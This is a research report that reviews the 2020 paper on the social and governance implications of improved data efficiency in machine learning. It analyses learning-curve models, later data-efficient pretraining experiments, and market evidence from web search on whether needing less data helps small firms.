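# Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency in Machine Learning

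## The 2020 paper and its model of data efficiency

Most machine learning systems need many examples to learn from. An image classifier may train on more than a million labelled photographs, whereas a person can learn to recognise an unfamiliar written character after seeing it once. Data efficiency is the performance a system reaches for a given amount of training data, and it rises when less data gives the same result. Researchers want to improve it because data from medical tests, robot trials and expert judgements is expensive to collect, and for some subjects, such as ancient languages, the number of existing texts is limited.

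In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what would follow if this research succeeded. Aaron Tucker, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worked on the paper as a summer fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe were based. The paper appeared at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, in New York in February 2020. They found that machine learning applications would become easier to build, but that large AI firms might gain more than small ones from the better performance. This only partly supported the common expectation that large datasets protect the firms that hold them, and that data-poor firms would catch up if systems needed less data. They also judged that the effects on privacy, data markets, robustness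 and misuse could go either way.

The expectation rests on a belief about how much data matters, and the paper cites the investor and author Kai-Fu Lee as an example. Lee argued in the 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that, past a certain threshold of computing power and engineering talent, "the quantity of data becomes decisive". The Thinking Ahead Institute's *Book review AI superpowers* (2020) summarises the argument more bluntly: mid-level engineers with much more data usually beat a world-class expert. In an interview with Project Syndicate, Lee listed huge datasets first among China's structural advantages in AI. The force of such claims can change if the amount of data needed changes.

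### Data efficiency and the AI production function

Economists use the term production function for the relation between a process's inputs and outputs. Tucker and colleagues adapt this idea to define an AI production function, which relates the inputs to an AI system (data, computation, and algorithms) to the system's performance, but not to what the owner then earns or achieves with it. Data efficiency is one aspect of this function. It is close to what computer scientists call sample complexity, but inverted so that a higher value is better.

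Several lines of research improve data efficiency. Transfer learning applies what a system has learned from one dataset to another task. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues trained language models on ordinary text and then on Python code. When Python data was scarce, these models needed far less of it than models trained from scratch. Few-shot learning aims to build systems that can handle something new after a handful of examples. One system cited in the 2020 paper could generate a fake video of a person from as few as 32 frames.

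Active learning selects the examples from which a system would learn most. Google Research (2025) published one such method under a headline announcing a 10,000-fold reduction in training data. According to *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), a language model first labels a large pool of examples, clustering then finds the borderline examples where positive and negative labels overlap, and human experts label only those. Finally, better sensors put more information into each example. A robot that learns to grip objects from camera images alone has no direct record of force or texture, which touch sensors do capture (*A Visuo-Tactile Data Collection System with Haptic Feedback for Coarse-to-Fine Imitation Learning*, 2026).

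### The curve and its two assumptions

The 2020 paper uses a small model centred on the data-to-performance curve, a function f that gives the performance f(d) of a system trained on a quantity d of data. Performance can be any measure on which a higher number is better, such as the share of correct answers.

Tucker and colleagues make two assumptions about the curve. More data always helps: if d′ > d, then f(d′) > f(d). And returns eventually diminish: there is some quantity m beyond which a further amount Δ adds less to a large dataset than to a smaller one, so that for d′ > d > m,

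f(d′ + Δ) − f(d′) < f(d + Δ) − f(d).

The word "eventually" matters because real curves often rise slowly at first, before diminishing returns set in. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *How much data is needed to train a medical image deep learning*, trained a network to tell which part of the body a CT scan shows. With 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 training images per body part, its accuracy was roughly 8, 17, 52, 77, 90 and 96%. Each added image raised accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points between 5 and 10 images, 3.4 between 10 and 20, and only 0.06 between 100 and 200.

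Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found a similarly shaped curve on a much larger scale in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained systems for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on successively larger portions of big datasets. They distinguish a region of very small datasets, where a system does little better than guess, from a long middle region of steady improvement. They expect most real applications to eventually reach a floor of irreducible error, though none of theirs had. The claim that "more data always helps" is not strictly true, because the curve is flat at both ends. This matters little to the argument of Tucker and colleagues, who say their assumptions are stronger than it needs.

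Learning curves that turn downwards are harder to reconcile with the 2020 model. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how the error rates of about two dozen standard classification algorithms changed with the amount of training data on 72 curated datasets of tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). Performance got significantly worse somewhere as data grew on 11.1% of the curves, 10.3% significantly violated diminishing returns, and 14.3% did at least one of these. The 10.3% figure overstates the problem for the 2020 model, because Yan and colleagues required diminishing returns along the whole curve, while Tucker and colleagues required them only beyond some point. The 7.1% of curves on which performance fell and had not recovered at the largest amount of training data are harder for the model to accommodate.

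The share of badly behaved curves varies by algorithm. Yan and colleagues, who did not tune the algorithms' settings, found misbehaviour in 1.5% of the curves for decision trees, 27.9% for a simple type of neural network, and 58.1% for one variety of support vector machine. A survey, *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022), also treats badly behaved curves as exceptions, but places them mainly in deep learning. The 2020 paper cites one such exception. *Impact of Training Dataset Size on Neural Answer Selection Models* (Linjordet and Balog, 2019) found that most of the systems tested did not improve as expected with more data. Tucker and colleagues point out that this experiment held model size fixed while the dataset grew. The two assumptions seem to describe the usual case fairly well for developers who enlarge the model along with the dataset.

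### Three forms of improvement and two effects

Greater data efficiency replaces f with a new, higher curve. The simplest version is an additive gain, f(d + c) with c > 0, which has the same effect as giving everyone the same amount of extra data. Tucker and colleagues suggest this model for transfer learning and for training on simulated data. A multiplicative gain, f(a·d) with a > 1, has the same effect as enlarging everyone's dataset by the same factor. They suggest it for active learning and better sensors, which make each example more informative. Both are special cases of f(g(d)), where g is any continuous, increasing function with g(d) greater than d. One can read g(d) as the effective size of a dataset of actual size d.

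Who gains more from better data efficiency depends on whether the improvement is additive or multiplicative. Suppose one actor has 1,000 examples and another has 10 million. An additive gain of 50,000 examples makes the first actor's effective dataset 51 times as large and the second's half a percent larger. A multiplicative gain increases both by the same proportion, which adds far more effective examples to the second actor's dataset.

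Measured gains need not match either form exactly. Hernandez and colleagues studied models trained first on text and then on Python, and calculated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the text. For a given model size, this extra amount grew as the 0.18th power of the Python data the model was trained on. An exponent of 0 would make the extra amount constant and the gain additive, while an exponent of 1 would make the gain multiplicative. At 0.18, ten times as much Python increases the extra amount only about 1.5 times, so the result is closer to the additive form, as the 2020 paper had supposed. This relationship held when Python was scarce, but with abundant Python, small models did worse if they had trained on text first, which violates the condition that g(d) exceed d.

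The additive reading of transfer is also not settled. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a formula for a model's loss (its prediction error). In this formula, the loss above an irreducible minimum equals a power of the amount of task data times a factor that shrinks as pre-training increases. Shrinking that factor is algebraically the same as multiplying the task dataset by a constant, so further pre-training gives a multiplicative gain. The study notes that other formulas might predict the data better.

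Any of these forms has two effects. The access effect is that actors need less data to reach a given level of performance. Since g(d) > d and g is continuous, some d′ smaller than d satisfies g(d′) ≥ d, and therefore f(g(d′)) ≥ f(d). With a tenfold multiplicative gain, a result that used to take 100,000 examples takes 10,000, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that every actor gets higher performance from the data it already has. Since g(d) > d and more data always helps, f(g(d)) > f(d). With the same tenfold gain, an actor with 100,000 examples gets the performance that previously took a million. On a graph, both effects are the same shift of the curve, which is leftward for a fixed level of performance and upward for a fixed amount of data. The common expectation about data-poor firms is based only on the leftward shift.

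### What the model leaves out

Tucker and colleagues set aside the considerable cost of compute, the computational resources used in training. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* notes that the computation needed for training scales with the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) times the number of data points. Where the parameters must grow along with the data, computation rises at least with the square of the dataset's size, so ten times the data requires at least a hundred times the computation. An actor with plenty of data but little compute may be unable to move along the curve at all. Greater data efficiency could ease this if smaller datasets made training cheaper, but it can also shift the expense elsewhere. The savings from transfer learning, for example, depend on somebody having paid for the earlier training.

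The performance effect also reaches everyone only if everyone has the same algorithms, which the paper assumes throughout. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, credit the 2020 paper and apply its two effects to spending on compute instead of data. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so more actors could afford a given result and each budget bought a better one. They argue that with equal access to such improvements, large investors in compute keep a performance advantage even as capabilities spread. They then consider unequal access. Large investors employ many talented researchers and may keep their algorithmic advances to themselves, which would widen the gap. The same reasoning applies to data. If only one firm has the technique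 behind g, only that firm's curve moves, and its rivals gain nothing from the access effect.

### Does a multiplicative gain raise the marginal value of data?

The paper's predictions about data markets, labelling work and surveillance depend on the marginal value of data (what one more unit adds) rather than the total value of all the data held. Any gain in efficiency raises the total value. Tucker and colleagues say that an additive gain lowers marginal value, because of diminishing returns, and that a multiplicative gain raises it "because of the chain rule". They leave open whether marginal value rises or falls overall, since the two kinds of gain have opposite effects.

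The claim about additive gains is sound because, beyond the point m, f′(d + c) is smaller than f′(d), where f′ is the slope of the curve. The claim about multiplicative gains needs a closer look, and the following check is this report's own. By the chain rule, which gives the slope of a function of a function, the new slope is a·f′(a·d). The factor a raises the slope, since each real example now counts as several. But f′ is now evaluated at a·d, further along the curve, where diminishing returns have made it smaller than f′(d). Whether the new slope is larger or smaller than the old one depends on the curve, as shown by three simple examples that satisfy both of the paper's assumptions.

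| Curve f(d) | Slope before the gain | Slope after the gain, a·f′(a·d) | Marginal value of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − k·d^(−α), with k and α positive | k·α·d^(−α−1) | old slope × a^(−α) | falls |
| k·log d, with k positive | k/d | k/d | unchanged |
| d^β, with β between 0 and 1 | β·d^(β−1) | old slope × a^β | rises |

The results in the table follow from a general test. Multiplying both slopes by d shows that the marginal value of data rises exactly when x·f′(x) is larger at x = a·d than at x = d. That product measures the gain from a proportional increase in data, so it corresponds to the steepness of the curve when performance is plotted against data on a scale where every step is a doubling. A multiplicative gain raises the marginal value of data if this curve is steeper at a·d than at d, lowers it if the curve is flatter there, and leaves it unchanged if the curve is a straight line.

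Tucker and colleagues' claim depends on which curve real systems follow. They describe Hestness and colleagues as showing that performance is proportional to some power of the amount of data, d^β, which is the only curve in the table for which the claim holds. But Hestness and colleagues fitted their power laws to error, which falls towards zero as data grows, with exponents mostly between −0.07 and −0.35. Performance is then one minus the error (or, for an unbounded loss, the negative of the loss), and its slope behaves as in the top row of the table. With exponents in that range, a tenfold multiplicative gain in data efficiency leaves the marginal value of data at between 85% and 45% of its former level. The figure is about 74% for Hestness and colleagues' translation systems and 50% for speech recognition.

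The same study also provides some of the best evidence that gains are multiplicative. Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures and training methods lowered the error curve without changing its exponent, which is what multiplying the dataset by a constant would do. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, lowered one language model's error by about 5%, as much as training on roughly 1.7 times the data would have. The marginal value of data therefore falls in the cases where the multiplicative form fits best.

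The paper's other sources are more mixed. Cho and colleagues fitted a curve on which accuracy approaches 100% as the remaining error shrinks by a power law, so marginal value falls. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues trained image systems on up to 300 million pictures and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the data, which leaves marginal value unchanged. They mention earlier work in which returns diminished even on a logarithmic scale, and suspect that smaller models and less varied pictures caused this.

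Only one cited study fits d^β, *Technical Considerations for Semantic Segmentation in MRI using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Desai, Gold and colleagues, 2019). It trained networks on scans from 5 to 60 patients to outline knee cartilage. Their accuracy score grew as a power of the number of patients, with an average exponent below 0.05, so a tenfold gain in data efficiency would raise the marginal value of data by 12% at most. The score cannot exceed 100%, so the formula must fail somewhere beyond the tested range. An error measure in the same experiment followed a power law at least as closely, which would put the same networks in the top row of the table.

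Transfer learning probably lowers the marginal value of a model's own data further. Hernandez and colleagues found that transferred data grows as the 0.18th power of the model's own data. Where transferred data makes up nearly all of the effective dataset, the marginal value of the model's own data therefore drops to about 18% of its former level on a logarithmic curve, and lower still on an error curve. Similarly, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that the amount of pre-training data had the largest effect on results, while the amount of task data had a comparatively modest one.

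Tucker and colleagues' claim holds only over part of the learning curve. If accuracy rises slowly at first, an efficiency gain that multiplies an actor's effective data can move the actor from the flat start of the curve to the steep part. In the CT experiment, going from 5 to 10 images per body part added 9 points of accuracy, going from 10 to 20 added 34, and going from 100 to 200 added 6. An actor with very little data might therefore find additional examples more valuable after an efficiency gain, while an actor with a lot of data finds them less valuable.

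The choice of performance measure can also determine whether a gain in data efficiency raises or lowers the value of extra data. Elsewhere in the paper, Tucker and colleagues count how many tasks a system completes, on average, before its first mistake. If the error rate is k·d^(−α), that number is d^α/k − 1, and an efficiency gain of a factor a multiplies its slope by a^α. For the image classifiers of Hestness and colleagues, whose error rate had an exponent of −0.309, a tenfold gain roughly halves the amount by which an extra photograph reduces the error rate and doubles the amount by which it lengthens the expected run of correct answers. After the gain, a firm that buys data to lengthen that run would want more of it, while a firm that buys data to reduce its number of errors would want less.

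## Training experiments that measure how much less data models need

In 2020, Tucker and colleagues knew of compilations that tracked the performance of machine learning over time, but none that tracked its data efficiency, and they recommended the subject for future research. Two public competitions now provide part of that record by fixing the amount of text while methods improve. BabyLM, a yearly contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words. Slowrun, set up by the research group Q Labs, allows 100 million tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one) and unlimited compute.

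A contest score shows how much a method improves performance, but not how much data it saves. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their automated research system led the 10-million-word BabyLM track in September 2026 with 42.25 points, against 41.80 for the best entry from another team. To measure the data saved, researchers train a reference system on datasets of several sizes and plot its loss. They then find how much data the reference would need to match the new method, and divide that by the amount the new method used. In the notation of the 2020 model, the result is g(d)/d. Hernandez and colleagues measured the benefit of transfer learning in units of data in 2021, and later studies have measured other improvements in the same way.

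### Learning from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute

Each year, the supply of web text grows by about 3%, while the compute used for pre-training (a language model's initial, general training) grows fourfold. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies how well a model could do if data were scarce and compute were unlimited. It compares three training recipes, each limited to 200 million tokens of web text.

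The standard recipe repeats the text several times and enlarges the model. Both steps help at first, but beyond a certain point the model starts to memorise its training text and predicts new text less well. The second recipe adds strong regularization, which discourages memorising. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which steadily pulls the model's parameters towards zero, and found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, loss kept falling as models grew. The third recipe adds ensembling, which means training several models separately on the same text from different random starting values and averaging their predictions. One explanation that Kim and colleagues cite is that each model learns only some of the useful patterns in the data, and different models learn different ones.

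| Recipe | Lowest loss | Data efficiency | Data efficiency without extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition and larger models | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| With strong regularization | 3.43 (extrapolated) | 2.29 | 2.09, with one model of 1.4 billion parameters |
| With regularization and ensembles | 3.17 (extrapolated) | 5.17 | 3.75, with five such models |

The headline result, the same loss with 5.17 times less data, is an estimate for an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely large models. Kim and colleagues calculated it by fitting a curve to the limits of other curves, and they warn that such estimates can be unreliable. The 3.75-fold gain is more reliable because they trained the ensemble that achieved it.

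An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one model of the same size. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another. They generated synthetic text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a student the size of one member on a mixture of that text and the original data. The best single model of this size had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the student 3.36. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the single model at an eighth of the ensemble's size. A student distilled from a single model of the same size also performed better than that model.

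The largest gain in data efficiency that Kim and colleagues report, 17.5-fold, comes from continuing to train Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight versions trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion averaged 39.2%. The comparison favours the ensemble, because the model with more data kept its original training settings. Even without ensembling, smaller batches and repeated passes over the 4 billion tokens raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%.

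### Later experiments and the tenfold result

Q Labs took the same approach further on Slowrun's 100 million tokens. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained eight models of 1.8 billion parameters for 32 passes each and averaged their predictions. This ensemble matched a reference model trained on almost 1 billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. They then saved many snapshots along two longer training runs, trained each snapshot partly to imitate the previous one, and gave more weight to those that added most to the combined prediction. This raised the gain to 12 times with the same total of 256 passes, and to 12.9 times with 960 passes.

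These figures are not directly comparable with the 5.17 of Kim and colleagues, who tuned their baseline's model size and number of passes. Q Labs' reference was a public recipe called nanochat, which had a loss of 4.73 on 100 million tokens. Q Labs' own model had a loss of 3.80 after one pass and 3.37 after four, which correspond to data efficiencies of about 2.3 and 4 on the same scale. A better-tuned model and repeated passes therefore explain a good part of the tenfold gain.

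Synthetic text has given smaller improvements. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), the same Stanford group had a language model rephrase each of its web documents up to 32 times. Adding the rephrasings improved data efficiency by a factor of 1.48. Expanding each document into a much longer one, by inserting generated reasoning between its pieces, raised the factor to 1.80. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on far more than 200 million tokens, wrote the additions. The group argues that the gains do not come only from this larger model's knowledge, but it has not yet repeated the experiment with a generator limited to the same data.

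The order of training data also matters. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained small models on 4 million tokens from a target subject and up to 4 billion tokens of general web text. Developers usually mix general text back in during the final stage to stop a model forgetting, but doing so also improved learning of the target subject. The gain was 1.87-fold for following instructions, 1.49-fold for mathematics and 1.09-fold for code. A different learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model during training, brought gains of 2.8-fold, 6.4-fold and 9.9-fold on the same three subjects.

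### Better corpora and better recipes, 2019 to 2025

Most estimates of progress over time are about compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reviewed estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. They range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The reviewer gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, and suspected that better data accounted for much of the reduction.

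In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and Jerry Han ran an experiment to separate the effect of better training recipes from that of better data. They took a published model recipe and a public text corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small language models on the combinations. At a budget of 10^19 arithmetic operations, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 one cut the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12.0. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. Because the two savings overlap, changing both cut it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year, rather than the 44 that multiplying the separate figures would give.

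All these numbers are reductions in compute, and the reductions in data are smaller. Training compute depends on both model size and the number of tokens, so if the two scale in equal proportion, a 12.0-fold reduction in compute means about 3.5 times fewer training tokens, and a 3.7-fold reduction means 1.9 times fewer. Developers also didn't necessarily collect less text. The 2019 corpus held about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, while the 2025 corpus was heavily filtered from much larger scrapes of the web.

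Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for the largest models. Filtering helps small models most because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Large models may do better with more text, even if its average quality is lower. Many changes to model recipes also helped keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that does not appear in small runs. The experiment left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks.

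### The comparison with human learning

Patel had argued more broadly in a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that it is unclear whether their ability to learn from few examples has improved much. A person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. The largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, between 50,000 and more than a million times as much. Teenagers also need little practice to learn to drive, about 20 hours.

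Patel also argues that evolution did not do the equivalent of pre-training for us, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store what a model of several terabytes has learned. Another objection is that people also learn from sight and sound, which would bring their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf receive much less of this input and are no less intelligent.

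A third objection is that the brain is simply larger than today's models, and larger models need less data. Here Patel relies on the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E a floor that no model can beat. An infinitely large model removes the term A/N^α. The data term can then grow to fill the gap, which means using less data for the same loss. If the original model had the best size for its compute budget, the two terms stood in the ratio β to α, and the data requirement falls by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that is about 8.5, close to the tenfold figure in the essay. The limit applies to one training recipe in which the model sees its text once, and ensembles and regularization can add to it. Even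 so, a further gain of the size that Q Labs measured would close little of a gap of 50,000 or more.

Some readers replied that the comparison uses the wrong measure. People would do much worse than language models at predicting the next word of a web page, so equal loss does not imply equal ability. They thought it would be fairer to compare how quickly each learns something new. A model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar language from material in its prompt, perhaps from fewer examples than a person would need. Another reply was that a small fall in loss might make a model learn later tasks much faster.

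Both sides can be right, because they are counting different data. The 2020 model includes only the data for the task at hand. By that measure, a business that solves a task with ten examples in a prompt is highly data-efficient, however much data the developer used in pre-training. Patel's best evidence against this reply also concerns models that have finished pre-training. Developers still pay hundreds of experts for examples of each professional skill, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers. Learning within a prompt is evidently not yet good enough to replace those examples.

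### Which gains are additive and which multiplicative

The ensemble experiments suggest that the gain is multiplicative. Kim and colleagues repeated their comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The curves for their three recipes had nearly the same exponent, 0.23 to 0.24, and approached nearly the same floor, which implies that the data saving is a constant factor at every dataset size. The researchers call this analysis preliminary. If it holds, then by the formula for error curves given earlier, a 5.17-fold gain lowers the marginal value of data to about two-thirds of its former level.

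Training on artificial patterns before real text looks more like an additive gain. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) first trained models on sequences of nested brackets or on the output of simple grid simulations. This helped when the models were then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but the advantage had disappeared by 1 billion, as would be expected of a fixed bonus. When the artificial data had to share a fixed compute budget with real text, it never helped, and repeated passes over 100 million real tokens gave a lower loss.

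Transfer learning falls in between. The Python experiments of Hernandez and colleagues came out closer to the additive form, but they covered only one pair of subjects. How much a task gains from more pre-training data also depends on how the model is pre-trained. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 120 models pre-trained on one large collection of heart recordings and then tested on other heart datasets. Loss on those datasets fell with more pre-training data, and the exponent describing how fast it fell was up to 16 times as large for models pre-trained without diagnostic labels as for those pre-trained with them.

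More pre-training may not remove the need for task data. The formula in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* includes a "transfer gap", the loss that would remain after unlimited pre-training and that only task data can reduce. Where this gap is large, an actor with little data gains little from someone else's larger general model.

### Exchanging compute for data

Most of these methods save data by using more compute, which the 2020 model leaves out. Q Labs' eight models processed 25.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, to match a reference model trained on about 1 billion. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took almost 3 × 10^20 operations. The gains from extra compute also shrink steadily. Going from 256 to 960 passes nearly quadrupled the training but raised data efficiency only from 12 to 12.9.

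Extra compute does not help without the right method. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that an earlier recipe for training on 100 million tokens reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10^19 operations and got worse with more compute. They adjusted the training settings to the size of each run and added ensembles, which lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same compute and to just under 3.20 with ten times as much. They published their code, as did the Stanford and Q Labs teams, so other developers who can afford the compute can use these methods.

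Some gains need no extra compute. Kotha and Liang kept total training steps fixed, and their largest improvements came from the learning-rate schedule. But that schedule spans pre-training as well as the final stage, so developers can use it only if they train their own models or can obtain one saved before the end of pre-training. Distillation makes the finished model cheap to run, but someone must first pay to train the ensemble.

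The compute required is manageable for a small dataset but rises much faster than the amount of data, because larger datasets call for larger models. The access effect therefore depends on compute as well as data. A firm with a tenth of its rival's text can match the rival's performance only if it can pay for far more training on each token, and a rival with more compute can apply the same methods to its larger dataset first.

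## Evidence from markets on whether needing less data helps small firms

If a small firm can match a rival's performance with less data, it becomes a stronger competitor only if the added performance earns it something. The curve relating data to performance does not show whether it does. In 2020, Tucker and colleagues listed the relation between a system's performance and its value to the owner as a question for future research. Economists have since measured parts of this relation in web search.

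### The case for levelling, and four doubts

Tucker and colleagues give two reasons why greater data efficiency might reduce the lead of large AI firms. First, the access effect lets more firms offer a working product. Second, where performance has a ceiling, as in facial recognition, all firms eventually approach it and the absolute differences between them shrink. However, large organisations can benefit from the access effect too. A team inside one may be short of data, and lower requirements could let it build a prototype to win support for a bigger project.

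The paper's first reason for doubt is that data-rich firms tend to have more complements, which are the products, customers and market access that make an AI capability worth more to its owner. Many of these firms invested in machine learning because they had a large business to apply it to, such as digital advertising. If a better recommendation system raises users' engagement by 5%, a firm with fifty times as many users gains fifty times as much engagement. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if both firms grow by 5%, their market shares stay the same. The large firm pulls ahead only if it can turn its bigger absolute gain into a further advantage, for example by spending it on research.

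In winner-take-all markets, customers choose the best service, even if it is only slightly better than the rest. When data efficiency improves for every firm, the one with the most data still has the best system, so the improvement helps neither the leader nor its challengers.

Many products are worth little until they reach a performance threshold. Self-driving cars are the paper's example. If a gain in data efficiency lifts only a few data-rich firms over that threshold, the market becomes more concentrated.

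The last doubt is that a small improvement near the accuracy ceiling may be worth more to a data-rich firm than a large improvement at lower accuracy is worth to a data-poor one. This doubt undercuts one of the two reasons for levelling. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the average number of tasks completed before the first error from 99 to 999, and at 99.99% the average is 9,999. (The average is p/(1 − p) for a success rate of p, assuming that errors are independent and equally likely on every task.) A highly accurate system can also become a component of other systems, as when the Chinese payment service Alipay let customers pay by showing their faces.

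### A worked example with two firms

The effect on small firms depends heavily on the form of the gain and the measure of success, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose the error rate falls as d^(−0.3), where d is the number of training examples, which is close to what Hestness and colleagues found for image classifiers. If a small firm with 1,000 examples has an error rate of 10%, a large firm with 1,000,000 examples has an error rate of 1.26%. The table compares a tenfold multiplicative gain with an additive gain of 9,000 examples, both of which give the small firm an effective dataset of 10,000.

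| | Error: small firm | Error: large firm | Gap in error | Tasks before an error: small firm | Tasks before an error: large firm | Gap in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 1.26% | 8.7 points | 9 | 78 | about 69 |
| Multiplicative gain | 5.0% | 0.63% | 4.4 points | 19 | 157 | about 139 |
| Additive gain | 5.0% | 1.26% | 3.8 points | 19 | 79 | about 60 |

The multiplicative gain halves both firms' error rates, so it also halves the gap between them. But halving an error rate roughly doubles the average number of tasks completed before an error, so the gap between the firms on that measure doubles. Whether the small firm has caught up or fallen further behind depends on what customers pay for. An advertiser may care about the average error, whereas the operator of an unattended machine cares about how long it runs before it fails. The additive gain narrows both gaps because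 it hardly affects the large firm.

The same multiplicative gain can favour either firm, depending on the error rate a product needs. If the product needs an error rate below 1%, neither firm can sell it at first, and only the large firm can after the gain. If it needs an error rate below 6%, only the large firm can sell it at first, and both can after the gain. In a winner-take-all market, the small firm would have to overtake the large one. That would require a more than thousandfold gain that the large firm did not share, which is far larger than any gain Kim and colleagues measured.

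### What more data did for a small search engine

Search engines learn from their users. When many people who type the same query click on the same link, the engine can move that link up. Google has far more records of queries and clicks than any competitor, and economists disagree about how much of its lead in search comes from them. In the 2020 model, giving a search engine more data and reducing the amount it needs both raise its effective data, so evidence about one bears on the other.

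The effect of data is hard to isolate by comparing search engines, because their algorithms also differ. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, avoided this problem by working with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. Cliqz sorted a week of German users' queries from April 2020 into five groups by popularity, and the researchers drew 1,000 queries from each. Cliqz answered these queries using the same algorithm and index of web pages each time, but reduced the records of past clicks in steps from 100% to 0.1%. The researchers also collected answers from Google and Bing. For 493 of the queries, two research assistants and several hundred online workers rated the results on a seven-point scale without knowing which engine had produced them.

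For popular queries, Cliqz reached its best quality with about 20% of its data, and raters found its results about as good as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's quality fell only slightly between popular and rare queries. Users typed each query in the two least popular groups about once a week on average, but these queries made up 74% of all searches. Rare queries therefore account for the overall difference in quality between the engines.

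Klein and colleagues regard their estimates as cautious. They did not retrain the algorithm on the smaller datasets, which would probably have made its results worse, and they reduced all click counts in proportion, without the random noise of a truly smaller sample. However, they rounded the reduced counts down, so a link with a single recorded click lost it as soon as the data fell to 90%. The cuts for rare queries may therefore have been deeper than the percentages suggest. The experiment could not show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data, and Cliqz announced its closure soon afterwards.

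Klein and colleagues cite a trial in China that produced a similar result with a different method. When Lei, Chen and Sen cut off a smaller search engine's access to the market leader's data, users clicked on the smaller engine's search suggestions 4.6% less often.

### Whether better results win users

Better results help a small firm only if people notice them and switch. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied switching in a field experiment on American desktop users, 1,461 of whom completed it. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine and guided them through the settings, only 1.2% moved to Bing. When they offered users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those kept it when they later chose again without payment. Many Google users seem to have underestimated Bing because they had never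 used it.

A browser extension reversed the order of the results on each page for some of the people who had switched to Bing. They noticed and rated Bing's relevance lower, but Bing's share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower than among the others who had switched. This difference was not statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a loss of up to 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues measured the value of data using Microsoft's logs for 43,991 search terms that had not appeared on Bing in the previous year. They tracked how often users clicked on the top result as searches accumulated. Each doubling of the number of searches raised this click-through rate by about the same amount. They estimate that the rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if Bing had Google's data.

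They then combined the two halves in a simulation of the US desktop market, in which Google starts with an 88.9% share and Bing has the rest. Sharing Google's click data with Bing left Google's share at 88.9%. Removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality cut Google's share to 75.7%, and adding data sharing reduced it only to 75.6%. By contrast, making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking users to choose lowered Google's share by about 15 points.

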